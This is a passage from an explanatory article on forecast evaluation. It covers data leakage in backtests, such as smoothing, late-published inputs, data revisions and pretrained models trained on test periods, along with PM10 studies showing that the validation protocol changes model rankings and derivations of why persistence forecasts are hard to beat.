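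Cerqueira and colleagues used three kinds of model in each version, including a rule-based method and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise this choice because the experiment did nothing to help these models handle non-stationarity. A random forest cannot forecast above the highest value in its training data, so it fails on a steadily rising series however well the analyst tests it, and choosing its settings by any form of validation has limited value. They recommend treating the series first, for example by removing a steady trend or seasonal pattern and forecasting it separately, or by modelling the changes between successive values instead of the values themselves. If the resulting series is stationary, k-fold cross-validation of an autoregressive model is valid again.

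This is a fair warning about models, but much of the finding still holds. Many people apply such models to untreated series, and for them the experiment measured the right thing. An analyst also can't always tell whether a treatment has made the series stationary. Hewamalage and colleagues themselves prefer the rolling-origin backtest unless the series is short. They also warn that no procedure, including that one, can anticipate a sudden break that comes after the data end.

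Evidence from classification, where a model predicts a category instead of a number, suggests that leaks from the future do more damage when the data change more over time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of ignoring time on 129 datasets with dates. It used AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The leak inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average in datasets that drifted and had almost no effect in the others.

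### Smoothing or rescaling the whole series first

Readers can spot shuffled folds in the description of a test, but other leaks enter while the analyst prepares the data, before any split, and a rolling-origin backtest does not prevent them. Leakage is common across science. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* cites an audit by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields by 2023, and a later count of 648 papers from 30 fields.

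Suppose an analyst adds a smoothed copy of a random walk to the inputs of a model, using a centred three-point average:

$$s_t = \frac{y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1}}{3}$$

Multiplying by three and rearranging gives

$$y_{t+1} = 3s_t - y_t - y_{t-1}$$

Everything on the right carries the date $t$ or earlier, so it looks like legitimate input. A linear regression will find the weights 3, −1 and −1 and forecast the next value of an unpredictable series without error. The eight-value series shows the same thing:

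| Origin $t$ | $y_{t-1}$ | $y_t$ | $s_t$ | $3s_t - y_t - y_{t-1}$ | Actual $y_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 |

Wider averages leak values from further ahead. The same arithmetic recovers the next three days, one after another, from the history of a centred seven-day average. Even if a model's only inputs are the last value and the three-day average's gap from it, $s_t - y_t = (\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t)/3$, the best linear forecast has half the squared error of persistence.

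Smoothing the data afresh at each origin, using only values up to that date, keeps the test values out of the inputs. It does not repair the rows used for fitting. In the row for date $t-1$, the average $s_{t-1}$ still contains that row's own target, $y_t$, so the regression learns the weights 3, −1 and −1 as before. At the origin there is no next value to average, and software may fill in the mean of the two values it has. The forecast is then

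$$3 \cdot \frac{y_t + y_{t-1}}{2} - y_t - y_{t-1} = \frac{y_t + y_{t-1}}{2}$$

For a random walk, the model's error is $\varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_t/2$, with variance $1.25\sigma^2$. The model looked perfect, but its mean squared error is now 25 percent higher than that of persistence. Building every row, in fitting as well as in testing, only from data available on that row's date prevents this. An average of the last three values, $(y_t + y_{t-1} + y_{t-2})/3$, meets this condition because it uses no later values.

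The same fault is widespread in studies that decompose a series into slower and faster components and then forecast each one. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen works that decomposed all the data before splitting them. It also cites Wang and Wu's finding that adding a single new point significantly changes the components. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, found the problem in models of river flow and other water data, where the components contained future values and so made prediction errors falsely low.

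*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes three ways to keep future values out of a decomposition. Walk-forward decomposition decomposes only the data up to each origin and passes the latest part of each component to the model. A moving window decomposes only the recent values that serve as inputs. Padding uses a simple model to extend the series past the origin, so that the algorithm has values on both sides of the last real one. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that one decomposition method uses values from both sides of each date, decomposes the data again at every origin, and chooses the model's settings on the training data alone. The last step matters because picking the best of many models by their results on the test origins also uses information from the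 future.

Rescaling a series by its overall average is a subtler way to leak future information. The eight values average 13.625, but the first four average only 11.5. From origin 4, forecasting 11.5 for all four remaining values gives an MAE of 4.25, compared with 2.75 for persistence. Forecasting the overall average gives 2.13, which beats persistence only because that average includes the four values to be forecast. Computing averages, spreads and other summaries only from the training data, or from each input window, avoids this leak.

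Creating rows before splitting the data can also leak future values. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes how overlapping windows created before the split carry these values into the training set. With a seven-day horizon, each row has seven targets, so the six rows with origins just before the split have some targets after it. The analyst should split first and drop those rows.

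Replacing every value after the origin with an absurd one and rerunning the program catches most of these errors. If any forecast from that origin changes, future data has leaked into it. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, built a similar test into his software, altering all future revisions of the data and confirming that the forecasts stayed the same.

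### Inputs that arrive late

A table of past data shows which period each number describes, but rarely when the number was published. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner forecasts May sales at the end of April with the help of a national retail index. If the statistical office publishes the April index in the middle of May, the latest figure available at the origin is March's. In a table downloaded a year later, the April index sits in the same row as April's sales, and a backtest that ignores publication dates will use it.

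Hewamalage and colleagues give an example with a shorter delay. A model forecasts one day ahead using summary statistics for the whole of the current day. It can't run until midnight, so if the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they receive it on the day it is meant to predict. A backtest of electricity demand also uses information from the future if it includes the temperature recorded on the target day, since a real forecaster would have had only a weather forecast.

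The remedy is to store two dates with every number, the period it describes and the day it became available. The program should then use only numbers that were available by the origin. When the publication time is uncertain, Ahmed suggests repeating the test with an extra business day of delay. The same rule applies to the persistence baseline. If a monthly series is published a month late, the persistence forecast must repeat the latest value available at the origin, and a forecast for next month is two steps ahead of that value.

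### Series whose dates do not match

Global models, which learn from many series at once, can also leak future information when the series end on different dates. Suppose one shop's sales records end in December 2020 and another's end in December 2022, and an analyst reserves the last twelve months of each for testing. The first shop's test year is 2020. The second shop's training data run to December 2021, so the model can learn how the pandemic affected sales in 2020 before forecasting the first shop's sales for that year.

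A global model, which is fitted to many series at once, can be trained on information from the future even when each series is split correctly on its own, because the training data of one series may cover the test period of another. Hewamalage and colleagues say that this can easily happen with the series of the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, whose dates do not line up. The problem is smaller in business data, where the dates usually do line up. The analyst can prevent the leak by splitting all the series on the same calendar date rather than at the same distance from their ends. If the dates are missing, this is impossible, and a comparison with methods fitted to one series at a time may unfairly favour the global model.

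### Figures that change after publication

Agencies also revise official statistics after publishing them. As Ahmed explains, the employment estimate for January may have one value in February, another in March and a substantially different one after an annual revision. Economists call each published state of the data a vintage. A backtest that uses today's download gives the model corrected figures that no forecaster had at the time, even if all the dates are in order.

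ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps past vintages of economic series. Each record holds a value $x$ and the first and last dates, $v$ and $u$, on which it was current. The value to use at a forecast origin $o$ is the one for which

$$v \le o \le u$$

The analyst applies this rule at each origin to every observation and to the historical rows used in fitting. Ahmed warns that the oldest record in the archive may not be the first published figure, because a series can enter the archive after several revisions.

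The analyst must also decide which vintage counts as the outcome. A trader may care about the first published figure, and an economic historian about a later one. Ahmed proposes forecasting both the first figure and the one that is current 180 days later. The analyst can add the later figure to the fitting data only after those 180 days have passed.

One test of the effect of hindsight used two simulated monthly series with built-in revisions and 48 forecasts of each target. A simple autoregressive model used either the values available at each origin or the same observations with their later corrections.

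| Target | MAE, data as published | MAE, data with later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First published value | 0.979 | 1.173 |
| Value 180 days later | 0.748 | 0.671 |

Hindsight reduced the error in forecasts of the later value, but the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.045 to 0.203, so this could be chance. It made forecasts of the first published value worse, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Reporting errors in this simulation persist from month to month, so correcting them removes information that helps predict the error in the next first release. Leakage therefore does not always make a model look better. These figures come from simulated data and don't show how much hindsight matters for real employment or output data.

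### Models that have already trained on the test period

Developers fit pretrained forecasting models to huge collections of series, and users apply them to new series without further training. If the collection included the test period, the model's parameters already contain information from that period. None of the precautions above can remove this information, and altering future values to check for leaks will not reveal it, because the leak happened before the backtest began.

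*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) estimated the effect of test data leaking into training by comparing two versions of Moirai, a time series foundation model. One was trained on data that did not overlap with the test set. The other was a published version whose training data contained 0.1 percent of the test data. The comparison used mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages each absolute error as a percentage of the actual value. The published version's MAPE was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The reduction was greatest for the largest model, averaging 34 points.

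The gap is surprisingly large for so small an overlap, and part of it may have another cause, because the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data. Larger models gained more, which fits the idea that they memorise more, but they could also have made better use of the different data.

Overlap between training and evaluation data is hard to avoid. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a count from the same work covering 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6 percent of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data.

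The obvious remedy is to test on dates after the model's training cut-off, the date of the newest data used to train it. Developers do not always give a single date. For example, the training data for TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, include Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google searches up to the end of 2022, a large public collection of series and some artificial series. Ebrahim and colleagues tested it on 101 economic series observed after the documented data and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and classical methods. Chronos-2, which did well in Neupane's electricity benchmark, has a published inventory of training collections, but Ahmed points out that dataset names alone are not enough to determine whether a particular series was included. He advises recording the exact version of the model, its known cut-off and the evidence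 about its training data, and marking the overlap between training and test data as unknown when it cannot be established.

Another remedy is to test on simulated data. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so the model could not have trained on them. It could still have trained on similar ones, since part of its training data was artificial. Simulated series also can't show how a model would do on a particular company's sales. Before producing any forecast, Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods, error measures and hypotheses in a written protocol dated 8 September 2026, and they recorded every departure from it. A protocol like this stops researchers from adjusting the test after they know the results, but it doesn't prevent a model from having trained on the test period.

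The strongest safeguard is to register forecasts before the outcomes exist. The forecaster freezes the model, issues the forecasts and stores them with a timestamp and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Ahmed recommends this for future studies. It rules out overlap with the test period and the use of later revisions. It also exposes late inputs, because a program that needs data nobody has yet will fail to run. However, a test with a twelve-month horizon takes a year to produce its first complete set of errors, and those all come from a single origin.

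## Whether one split and many origins choose the same model

A single split and a rolling-origin backtest can rank models differently even when both use the same data and keep future values out of the forecasts. Two linked studies from 2026 examined this for forecasts of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). One covered a single monitoring station in Spain, and the other repeated the comparison at 790 stations in Europe and the United States.

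### One station in Elche

García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, used 2,350 daily PM10 averages from 2017 to 2024 at a station in Elche, Spain. They compared persistence with XGBoost and SARIMA for forecasts one to seven days ahead. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees. SARIMA, a classical seasonal model, combines recent values and errors with those from the same point in earlier seasons, which in this study are weeks.

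They reported accuracy as a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of a model's error to that of persistence. A skill of 0.25 means the model's error is a quarter smaller than persistence's, and a negative skill means it is larger.

For the single split, García Crespi and colleagues trained XGBoost on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 325 days of 2023. It beat persistence at all seven leads, with skill between 0.231 and 0.299. They then ran a rolling-origin backtest over 2020 to 2023, refitting XGBoost every month on an expanding window, which gave 47 usable months. In this backtest, XGBoost did worse than persistence one day ahead, with an average skill of −0.192. Its skill was −0.022 at three days, close to zero at two and four days, and between 0.067 and 0.137 at five to seven days.

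SARIMA had positive skill at every lead in the rolling-origin backtest, from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at six days, and it beat XGBoost throughout. García Crespi and colleagues call this a reversal of the ranking, but they report SARIMA's results only for the rolling origins, so SARIMA may have beaten XGBoost under the single split too. They did show that the order of XGBoost and persistence changed at short leads.

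Even that change has several possible causes. The single split covered only 2023, while the rolling origins also covered 2020 to 2022, including the pandemic. The early fits had only three years of data, with nearly half the days of 2017 missing. XGBoost might have done badly in 2020 and well in 2023 under either protocol. Comparing the two protocols' scores for 2023 alone would have helped separate the effect of the period from that of the protocol.

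The averaging may matter too. García Crespi and colleagues computed a skill score for each month and averaged the scores. A skill score can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a calm month, when persistence makes tiny errors, can greatly lower the mean. Suppose persistence has an RMSE of 10 in one month and 2 in the next, and a model has 7 and 4. The monthly skills are 0.3 and −1, with a mean of −0.35. Pooling the errors of both months, if they have equally many days, gives the model a skill of 0.21. Averaging can't fully explain the result in Elche, since XGBoost failed to beat persistence one day ahead in 34 of the 47 months. But the mean of −0.192 is not directly comparable with a skill computed once over a whole year.

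The pseudocode in the paper's appendix, which does pool the errors, contains a different problem. It fits and runs each model on data up to day $t-1$ but lets persistence use the value for day $t$. A model's "one day ahead" forecast is then really two days ahead. For a random walk, the handicap would give even the best possible model a skill of

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{h+1}{h}}$$

at lead $h$, which is −0.41 at one day and −0.07 at seven. PM10 is not a random walk, and the actual program may differ from the pseudocode. Still, a handicap that shrinks with the lead would produce something like XGBoost's profile. It would not explain why SARIMA did better, if SARIMA faced the same handicap.

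García Crespi and colleagues also propose a summary figure, the predictability horizon, which is the longest lead at which a model has positive skill. XGBoost's horizon is seven days under both protocols, although it lost to persistence at one and three days in the rolling-origin backtest. SARIMA's horizon is also seven days. They advise reading the horizon alongside the skill at every lead, since a model can have a long horizon and still lose to persistence at shorter leads.

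They ran no significance tests and warn that the results apply to one station.

### The same comparison at 790 stations

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, tested whether the Elche result was specific to that station. They used daily PM10 data from 2015 to 2023 for 425 European background stations, which are away from direct traffic and industrial sources, and for 365 monitors in the United States. They kept the same three models and seven leads.

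Their main improvement was to score both protocols on the same days at the same lead times, with forecasts from the start of each month in the last two years of each series. They refitted the models every month for the rolling-origin backtest, but fitted them only once for the single split, on the first 75 percent of the data before the test period. Persistence has nothing to fit, so its errors should be the same under both protocols, and any change in the ranking must come from SARIMA or XGBoost.

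To measure how far a ranking moves, Monahan and da Silva define a Protocol Sensitivity Score. At each lead they compare the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. If $D_h$ of the $P$ pairs change order at lead $h$, then $1 - \tau_h = 2D_h/P$. The score is the average over the seven leads:

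$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{h=1}^{7}\left(1 - \tau_h\right) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{h=1}^{7}\frac{2D_h}{P}$$

The distance $1 - \tau$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, is twice the share of model pairs that change order. It is 0 for identical rankings, 2 for completely reversed rankings, and 1 on average for unrelated rankings. If the single split ranks three models XGBoost, SARIMA, persistence and the rolling origins rank them SARIMA, XGBoost, persistence, one of the three pairs changes order and $1 - \tau$ is 0.67.

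A change in third place matters less than a change in first place, so they also counted the stations where the best model differed on at least four of the seven leads.

A score for the change of protocol means little without knowing how much rankings move when the protocol stays the same. Monahan and da Silva therefore made small changes within each protocol, again refitting every model and scoring the same targets. They moved the monthly refitting date by 15 days in the rolling-origin backtest, and moved the end of the training data by one month and by three months in the single split.

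| Change | Europe: score | Europe: winner changed | US: score | US: winner changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split to rolling origins | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
| Rolling origins, refitting date moved 15 days | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |
| Single split, end of training moved | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |

The European score of 0.801 means that 40 percent of the pairs changed order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings. Moving the refitting date reversed about 12 percent of pairs. The winning model changed at about 150 of the 425 European stations, or 35 percent. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 22 to 48 percent, because it accounts for the similarity of stations in the same country.

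The protocols disagreed most at the shortest lead. In Europe the score was 0.910 at one day and about 0.591 at seven days, and the two protocols led to different best models for one-day forecasts at 47.3 percent of stations. A city choosing a model for next-day warnings could therefore end up with a different one depending on the protocol.

Monahan and da Silva tested two simpler explanations for why the rankings differ. The first is that the single-split models were out of date, since the gap between fitting and testing is about 637 days at the median European station. When they closed the gap by extending the training data to the start of the test period, the European score fell only from 0.801 to 0.773. The second is that the result depended on one refitting date or one training boundary. Combining the rankings from up to 15 runs with different settings left the share of changed winners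 in Europe between about 33 and 37 percent. These checks rule out both explanations but don't establish what makes the rankings differ.

Monahan and da Silva also fixed their method in writing and applied it once to European stations that had played no part in the main analysis. The winner changed at 20.3 percent of 271 further background stations and at 23.1 percent of 520 traffic and industrial stations. Both rates are lower than in the main analysis, so its estimate of one station in three may be somewhat high. They call the original 425 stations a census of eligible background stations, so it is odd that 271 were left over.

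Adding candidates made the choice less stable. With nine models, including exponential smoothing, a seasonal naive forecast and a second tree-based learner, the winner changed at 60.2 percent of European stations and 67.4 percent of American ones, because several flexible models were nearly tied for first place. The European score still fell from 0.801 to 0.540, because persistence stayed near the bottom under both protocols and pairs of models with a settled order lower the score. Moving the refitting date by 15 days changed the winner at 22.8 percent of European stations, up from 4.9 percent with three models.

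### Scoring the same days

An earlier version of the 15-day test nearly led Monahan and da Silva to the opposite conclusion, because moving the calendar also moved the days on which they scored the forecasts. The score within the rolling-origin protocol was 0.721, almost as large as the 0.801 between protocols, so switching protocols seemed to matter little more than an arbitrary choice of date. When they moved only the refitting date and scored the same days, the score within the protocol fell to 0.230.

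The contrast was larger with nine models. The winning model changed at 85.9 percent of stations when only 0.5 percent of the scored combinations of day and lead matched, and at 22.8 percent when all of them matched.

One split and many origins can choose different models because they test on different sets of days, with different dust storms and calm spells, and each model handles some of these better than others. In the eight-value series used earlier, persistence beat drift from origin 5 but lost to it from origins 4 and 6, with no change to either method. Scoring from the start of each month for two years gives only about 24 errors per model at each lead, so a single bad episode can decide which model comes first.

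The Elche comparison is hard to interpret because its two protocols shared at most the days of 2023, and in the larger study, changing only the days could reorder the models about as much as changing the protocol.

Models compared within one backtest should also be scored on the same targets, so Neupane checked that every method had forecast the same homes, origins and leads. *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality* (2026) scores every method on the same observed hours, excluding filled-in values. If any method lacks a forecast for a target, the analyst should drop that target for every method and report how many were dropped, because the remaining targets may be easier to forecast than the full set.

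Using identical targets removes one source of disagreement but does not make the winner reliable. The score of 0.721 suggests that, under either protocol, the best model on one set of 24 dates may well not be the best on another.

### Elche in the larger study

Elche was one of the most stable stations. Monahan and da Silva applied their method to it and got a score of 0.286, compared with a median of 0.857 for the 425 European stations. Only three of its 21 pairs (three pairs at each of seven leads) changed order, and the best model was the same under both protocols at every lead.

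They also tried to reproduce the original result with the European Environment Agency's data for the station, which has more valid days. XGBoost's skill one day ahead was +0.128 instead of −0.192. When they applied a stricter quality filter, closer to the original study's, XGBoost lost to persistence again, with a skill of −0.148, but SARIMA no longer dominated. They then ran 30 refitting calendars, and the choice of calendar accounted for 88.5 percent of the variation in XGBoost's one-day skill among the changes they tried. None of the three one-day comparisons between models was statistically significant.

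The best model reported for Elche switched from XGBoost under a single split to persistence under rolling origins. Only 0.9 percent of the European stations, about four, showed the same switch, while XGBoost was best under both protocols at 55.5 percent. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Elche that rolling origins usually show machine learning to be worse than persistence. The larger study supports the more general claim that changing the protocol often changes the best model, and this claim doesn't depend on the Elche result.

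### What a changed winner costs

Many of the changes were between models of similar accuracy. Monahan and da Silva used a Diebold-Mariano test to check whether differences in errors were larger than chance would produce, and rejected equal accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations. Rankings were steadier at those stations, with an average score of 0.624 compared with 0.844 at the others, but 0.624 is still a lot of movement.

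The two protocols also differed in how clearly they separated the models. At each station and lead, Monahan and da Silva identified the models that were indistinguishable from the best one. All three models were in that group in 65.3 percent of these cases under rolling origins, compared with 9.1 percent under the single split. An analyst who used only the single split would have been much more confident about which model was best.

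The PM10 results don't establish that the rolling-origin winner is the right model, even though a rolling-origin backtest resembles real use more closely. Monahan and da Silva treat both protocols as legitimate and did not check which protocol's winner forecast later data better.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) ran that kind of check in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, using 3,111 series, most of them daily. They applied ten validation procedures to the first 70 percent of each series, used each procedure to choose among 50 models, and measured how the chosen model did on the last 30 percent. All forecasts were one step ahead. The chosen model was the best one only 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random pick, but it was usually only slightly less accurate than the best. The table gives the median excess of the chosen model's RMSE over the best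 model's for five of the ten procedures.

| Procedure | All 3,111 series | 371 series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Successive test blocks, expanding window | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single split | 0.58% | 2.25% |

The single split was clearly the worst, and Cerqueira and colleagues advise against it unless the series is long. The expanding-window procedure, the closest in the table to a rolling-origin backtest, had about half its excess error. Differences among the other procedures were negligible. Even shuffled cross-validation, which estimates the size of a model's error poorly, chose models almost as well as the rest. A procedure that understates every model's error by a similar amount will still rank the models correctly.

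An extra error of half a percent will rarely matter to a forecaster, although results varied greatly between series and some had large losses. The success rate is low partly because of how success is defined. With 50 models, many of them variants of the same algorithm, several will be nearly tied, and the "best" is the best only on one final stretch of data.

Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, similarly found that for neural networks trained on many series, holding out whole series led to better model choices, but splitting by time gave slightly better error estimates.

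Monahan and da Silva tested only daily PM10, so we don't know whether their results carry over to other series. They say that series with different autocorrelation or seasonality may behave differently. Other choices in the design of a test can reverse a ranking on other data. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared forecasting methods on monthly sales through their company's marketplace for technical field work. The company's own method, which takes last year's value for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum, came second of 19 at forecasting the market total but 23rd of 25 at forecasting each of 1,887 customers separately. These two comparisons used different sets of methods, origins and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them with the same 19 methods and the same eight origins. The company's method was again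 second on the total and came 17th for individual customers.

They found a similar reversal on the public M5 retail data, where a method of the same type ranked first on the total and last on the individual series. The swings of individual customers largely cancel in a total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that almost any method can forecast. All of these tests used rolling origins, so an analyst who chooses the protocol carefully can still pick the wrong model by scoring totals when the business needs forecasts for each customer.

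## Why repeating the last value is hard to beat

Persistence uses only the last value of a series, yet it is often more accurate than fitted models. If the series is a random walk, a model can beat persistence only by luck. Many other series are so close to a random walk that, although a better forecast exists in principle, the errors made in estimating it cancel most or all of the gain.

### Why no model improves on it for a random walk

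In a random walk, the value $h$ steps after the origin is the last value plus all the changes since:

$$y_{t+h} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Each change averages zero whatever came before it, so the expected value at every lead is $y_t$. If every change has variance $\sigma^2$, the variances add up to $h\sigma^2$. Splitting the expected squared error into a variance and a squared distance, as with the spare part, gives for any forecast $x$ made at the origin

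$$E\left[(y_{t+h} - x)^2\right] = h\sigma^2 + (x - y_t)^2$$

If the next change is zero on average given the past, a forecast's expected squared error is the variance of that change plus the squared distance between the forecast and the last value. Repeating the last value makes that distance zero. A forecast three units away adds 9 to the expected squared error, however plausible the pattern behind it. If rises and falls are also symmetric, the last value is the median of the next value as well as its mean, so repeating it also gives the lowest expected absolute error.

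The same derivation gives a range around the forecast. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) estimates $\sigma^2$ as the average squared change from one value to the next. For normally distributed changes, its 95 percent range $h$ steps ahead extends about two standard deviations, $2\sigma\sqrt{h}$, on either side of the last value. If a shop's monthly bicycle sales followed a random walk with $\sigma$ = 5, the range would be about 10 bicycles either way one month ahead and 20 four months ahead.

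A backtest can still rank a worse model first. Suppose the changes are normal and a model's one-step forecasts always differ from the last value by a tenth of $\sigma$, up or down, with no relation to the next change. The model's expected MSE is 1 percent higher than that of persistence. Yet over 24 forecasts, about the number per lead at Monahan and da Silva's stations, it has a 40 percent chance of a lower measured MSE. That chance falls to 31 percent over 100 forecasts and 6 percent over 1,000. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute any such win purely to chance and say that a large enough data set should expose it.

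They name stock prices, wind speed and wind power as series close to random walks, where improvements over persistence are often only a few percent. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) makes the same point about daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, and criticises studies that compare a neural network only with a weak regression. A network's error in index points can't show that it has learned anything unless the study also reports the error of persistence on the same days.

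*Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018) describes a forecasting system that combined several classical methods. Its developers found no combination that did significantly better than persistence on their daily series, and they used persistence alone for about 90 percent of them. They treated a series as random if persistence had a percentage error below 5 percent on held-out data. That is a poor test for a random walk, since a series that rose by exactly 1 percent every day would pass it. The 90 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how little daily series move in a day, but such small movements also leave little error for a better model to remove.

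### Series that return slowly to their mean

Many series wander for a while and then drift back towards a typical level. The simplest model of this behaviour is the first-order autoregression:

$$y_{t+1} = \mu + \varphi\,(y_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean and $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current distance from the mean that remains, on average, one step later. With $\varphi$ = 0.95, a series now 20 above its mean will on average be 19 above it at the next step. Setting $\varphi$ to 1 gives a random walk, and 0 gives pure noise around the mean.

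After $h$ steps a share $\varphi^h$ of the distance remains, so the best forecast is $\mu + \varphi^h (y_t - \mu)$. Ca' Zorzi, Muck and Rubaszek (2015), in *Real Exchange Rate Forecasting and PPP*, derive its expected squared error and the amount that persistence adds. Write $V = \sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$ for the long-run variance of the series. Then

$$\text{best} = V(1-\varphi^{2h}) \qquad \text{persistence} = V(1-\varphi^{2h}) + V(1-\varphi^h)^2 = 2V(1-\varphi^h)$$

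Since $1-\varphi^{2h} = (1-\varphi^h)(1+\varphi^h)$, dividing the first by the second leaves

$$\frac{\text{best}}{\text{persistence}} = \frac{1+\varphi^h}{2}$$

With $\varphi$ = 0.95 and $h$ = 1, the ratio is 0.975, so even a forecaster who knew the process exactly could reduce the MSE by only 2.5 percent and the RMSE by about 1.3 percent. With $\varphi$ = 0.5, the MSE could fall by 25 percent.

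The constant forecast $\mu$ has an expected squared error of $V$ at every lead. Persistence has a lower expected squared error when $2(1-\varphi^h) < 1$, that is, when $\varphi^h > 1/2$. The table gives the largest possible cut in MSE at three leads and the last lead at which persistence beats the long-run mean.

| $\varphi$ | Lead 1 | Lead 6 | Lead 12 | Persistence beats the mean up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
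| 0.5 | 25% | 49% | 50% | a tie at lead 1 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 37% | 47% | lead 3 |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 13% | 23% | lead 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 3% | 6% | lead 68 |

The calculation extends to other stationary series if $\varphi^h$ is replaced by the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. The formula then gives the most that a linear forecast can gain from the last value and the mean alone. A forecast that also uses earlier values, the time of year or tomorrow's weather forecast may gain more. The ratio is therefore useful for checking whether a reported gain is plausible. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95 and a study reports a 30 percent cut in MSE one step ahead, the extra gain must come from other information, and the reader should check whether that information was available at the forecast origin.

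### Why fitted models fall short of the bound

Nobody knows $\mu$ and $\varphi$ exactly. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues use an approximation from 1980 for the cost of estimating both from $R$ observations. One step ahead, estimation adds about $2\sigma^2/R$ to the expected squared error. Persistence estimates nothing, but ignoring the pull towards the mean costs it $\sigma^2(1-\varphi)/(1+\varphi)$. The two costs are equal when

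$$R = \frac{2(1+\varphi)}{1-\varphi}$$

To match the accuracy of repeating the last value, the fitted model needs 6 observations when $\varphi$ = 0.5, 78 (six and a half years of monthly data) when $\varphi$ = 0.95, and 398 (33 years) when $\varphi$ = 0.99. With twice as many observations, it achieves half of the possible gain, or 1.25 percent for $\varphi$ = 0.95.

Most models have far more than two parameters. In an ordinary regression fitted to $R$ observations, each parameter adds roughly $\sigma^2/R$ to the MSE, so ten parameters fitted to 100 observations raise it by about 10 percent. When $\varphi$ is 0.95, the MSE of persistence is only 2.6 percent higher than that of the best forecast.

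Ca' Zorzi and colleagues tested this on the real exchange rates (exchange rates adjusted for differences in price levels) of nine major currencies. Using monthly data from 1975 to 2012, they compared persistence with two versions of the autoregression. Both versions estimated the mean from the latest 15 years. The first also estimated $\varphi$ from those years, while the second fixed $\varphi$ in advance so that half of any distance from the mean would disappear in five years. They took that half-life from research on pre-1990 data and began their forecasts in 1990, so the choice did not depend on the test results.

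The table shows the change in MSE relative to persistence, averaged over the nine currencies. The first column of results gives the theoretical bound for a series whose true half-life is five years.

| Months ahead | Best possible | Half-life fixed at five years | Speed estimated from 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6% | 0% | +3% |
| 12 | −6% | −3% | +9% |
| 24 | −12% | −9% | +5% |
| 60 | −25% | −23% | −8% |

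The version with the fixed half-life came close to the bound at long leads. The estimated version, which has the same form, did worse than persistence at one month for eight of the nine currencies and beat it on average only at the longest leads. If the half-life was five years, estimation error alone should have made the one-month forecasts only about half a percent worse. They were 3 percent worse, which suggests that something else also went wrong. Perhaps the mean itself moved, or the approximation understates the loss when $\varphi$ is so close to 1.

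The estimated model did worse with shorter histories. With a ten-year window, its MSE for the British pound three years ahead was more than 13 times that of persistence. A forecast 36 months ahead raises the estimate of $\varphi$ to the 36th power, so an estimate slightly above 1 sends the forecast far from any sensible value. Even with the half-life fixed, the model did worse than persistence for the Australian dollar and, at most leads, for the Canadian dollar. Among 18 other currencies, the fixed version beat persistence for nine, roughly tied for six and did worse for three.

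In *Exchange rate forecasting on a napkin*, Rubaszek and Ca' Zorzi draw the same lesson for ordinary exchange rates and advise forecasters not to estimate the speed of return. This works only if forecasters have a good value for that speed from another source.

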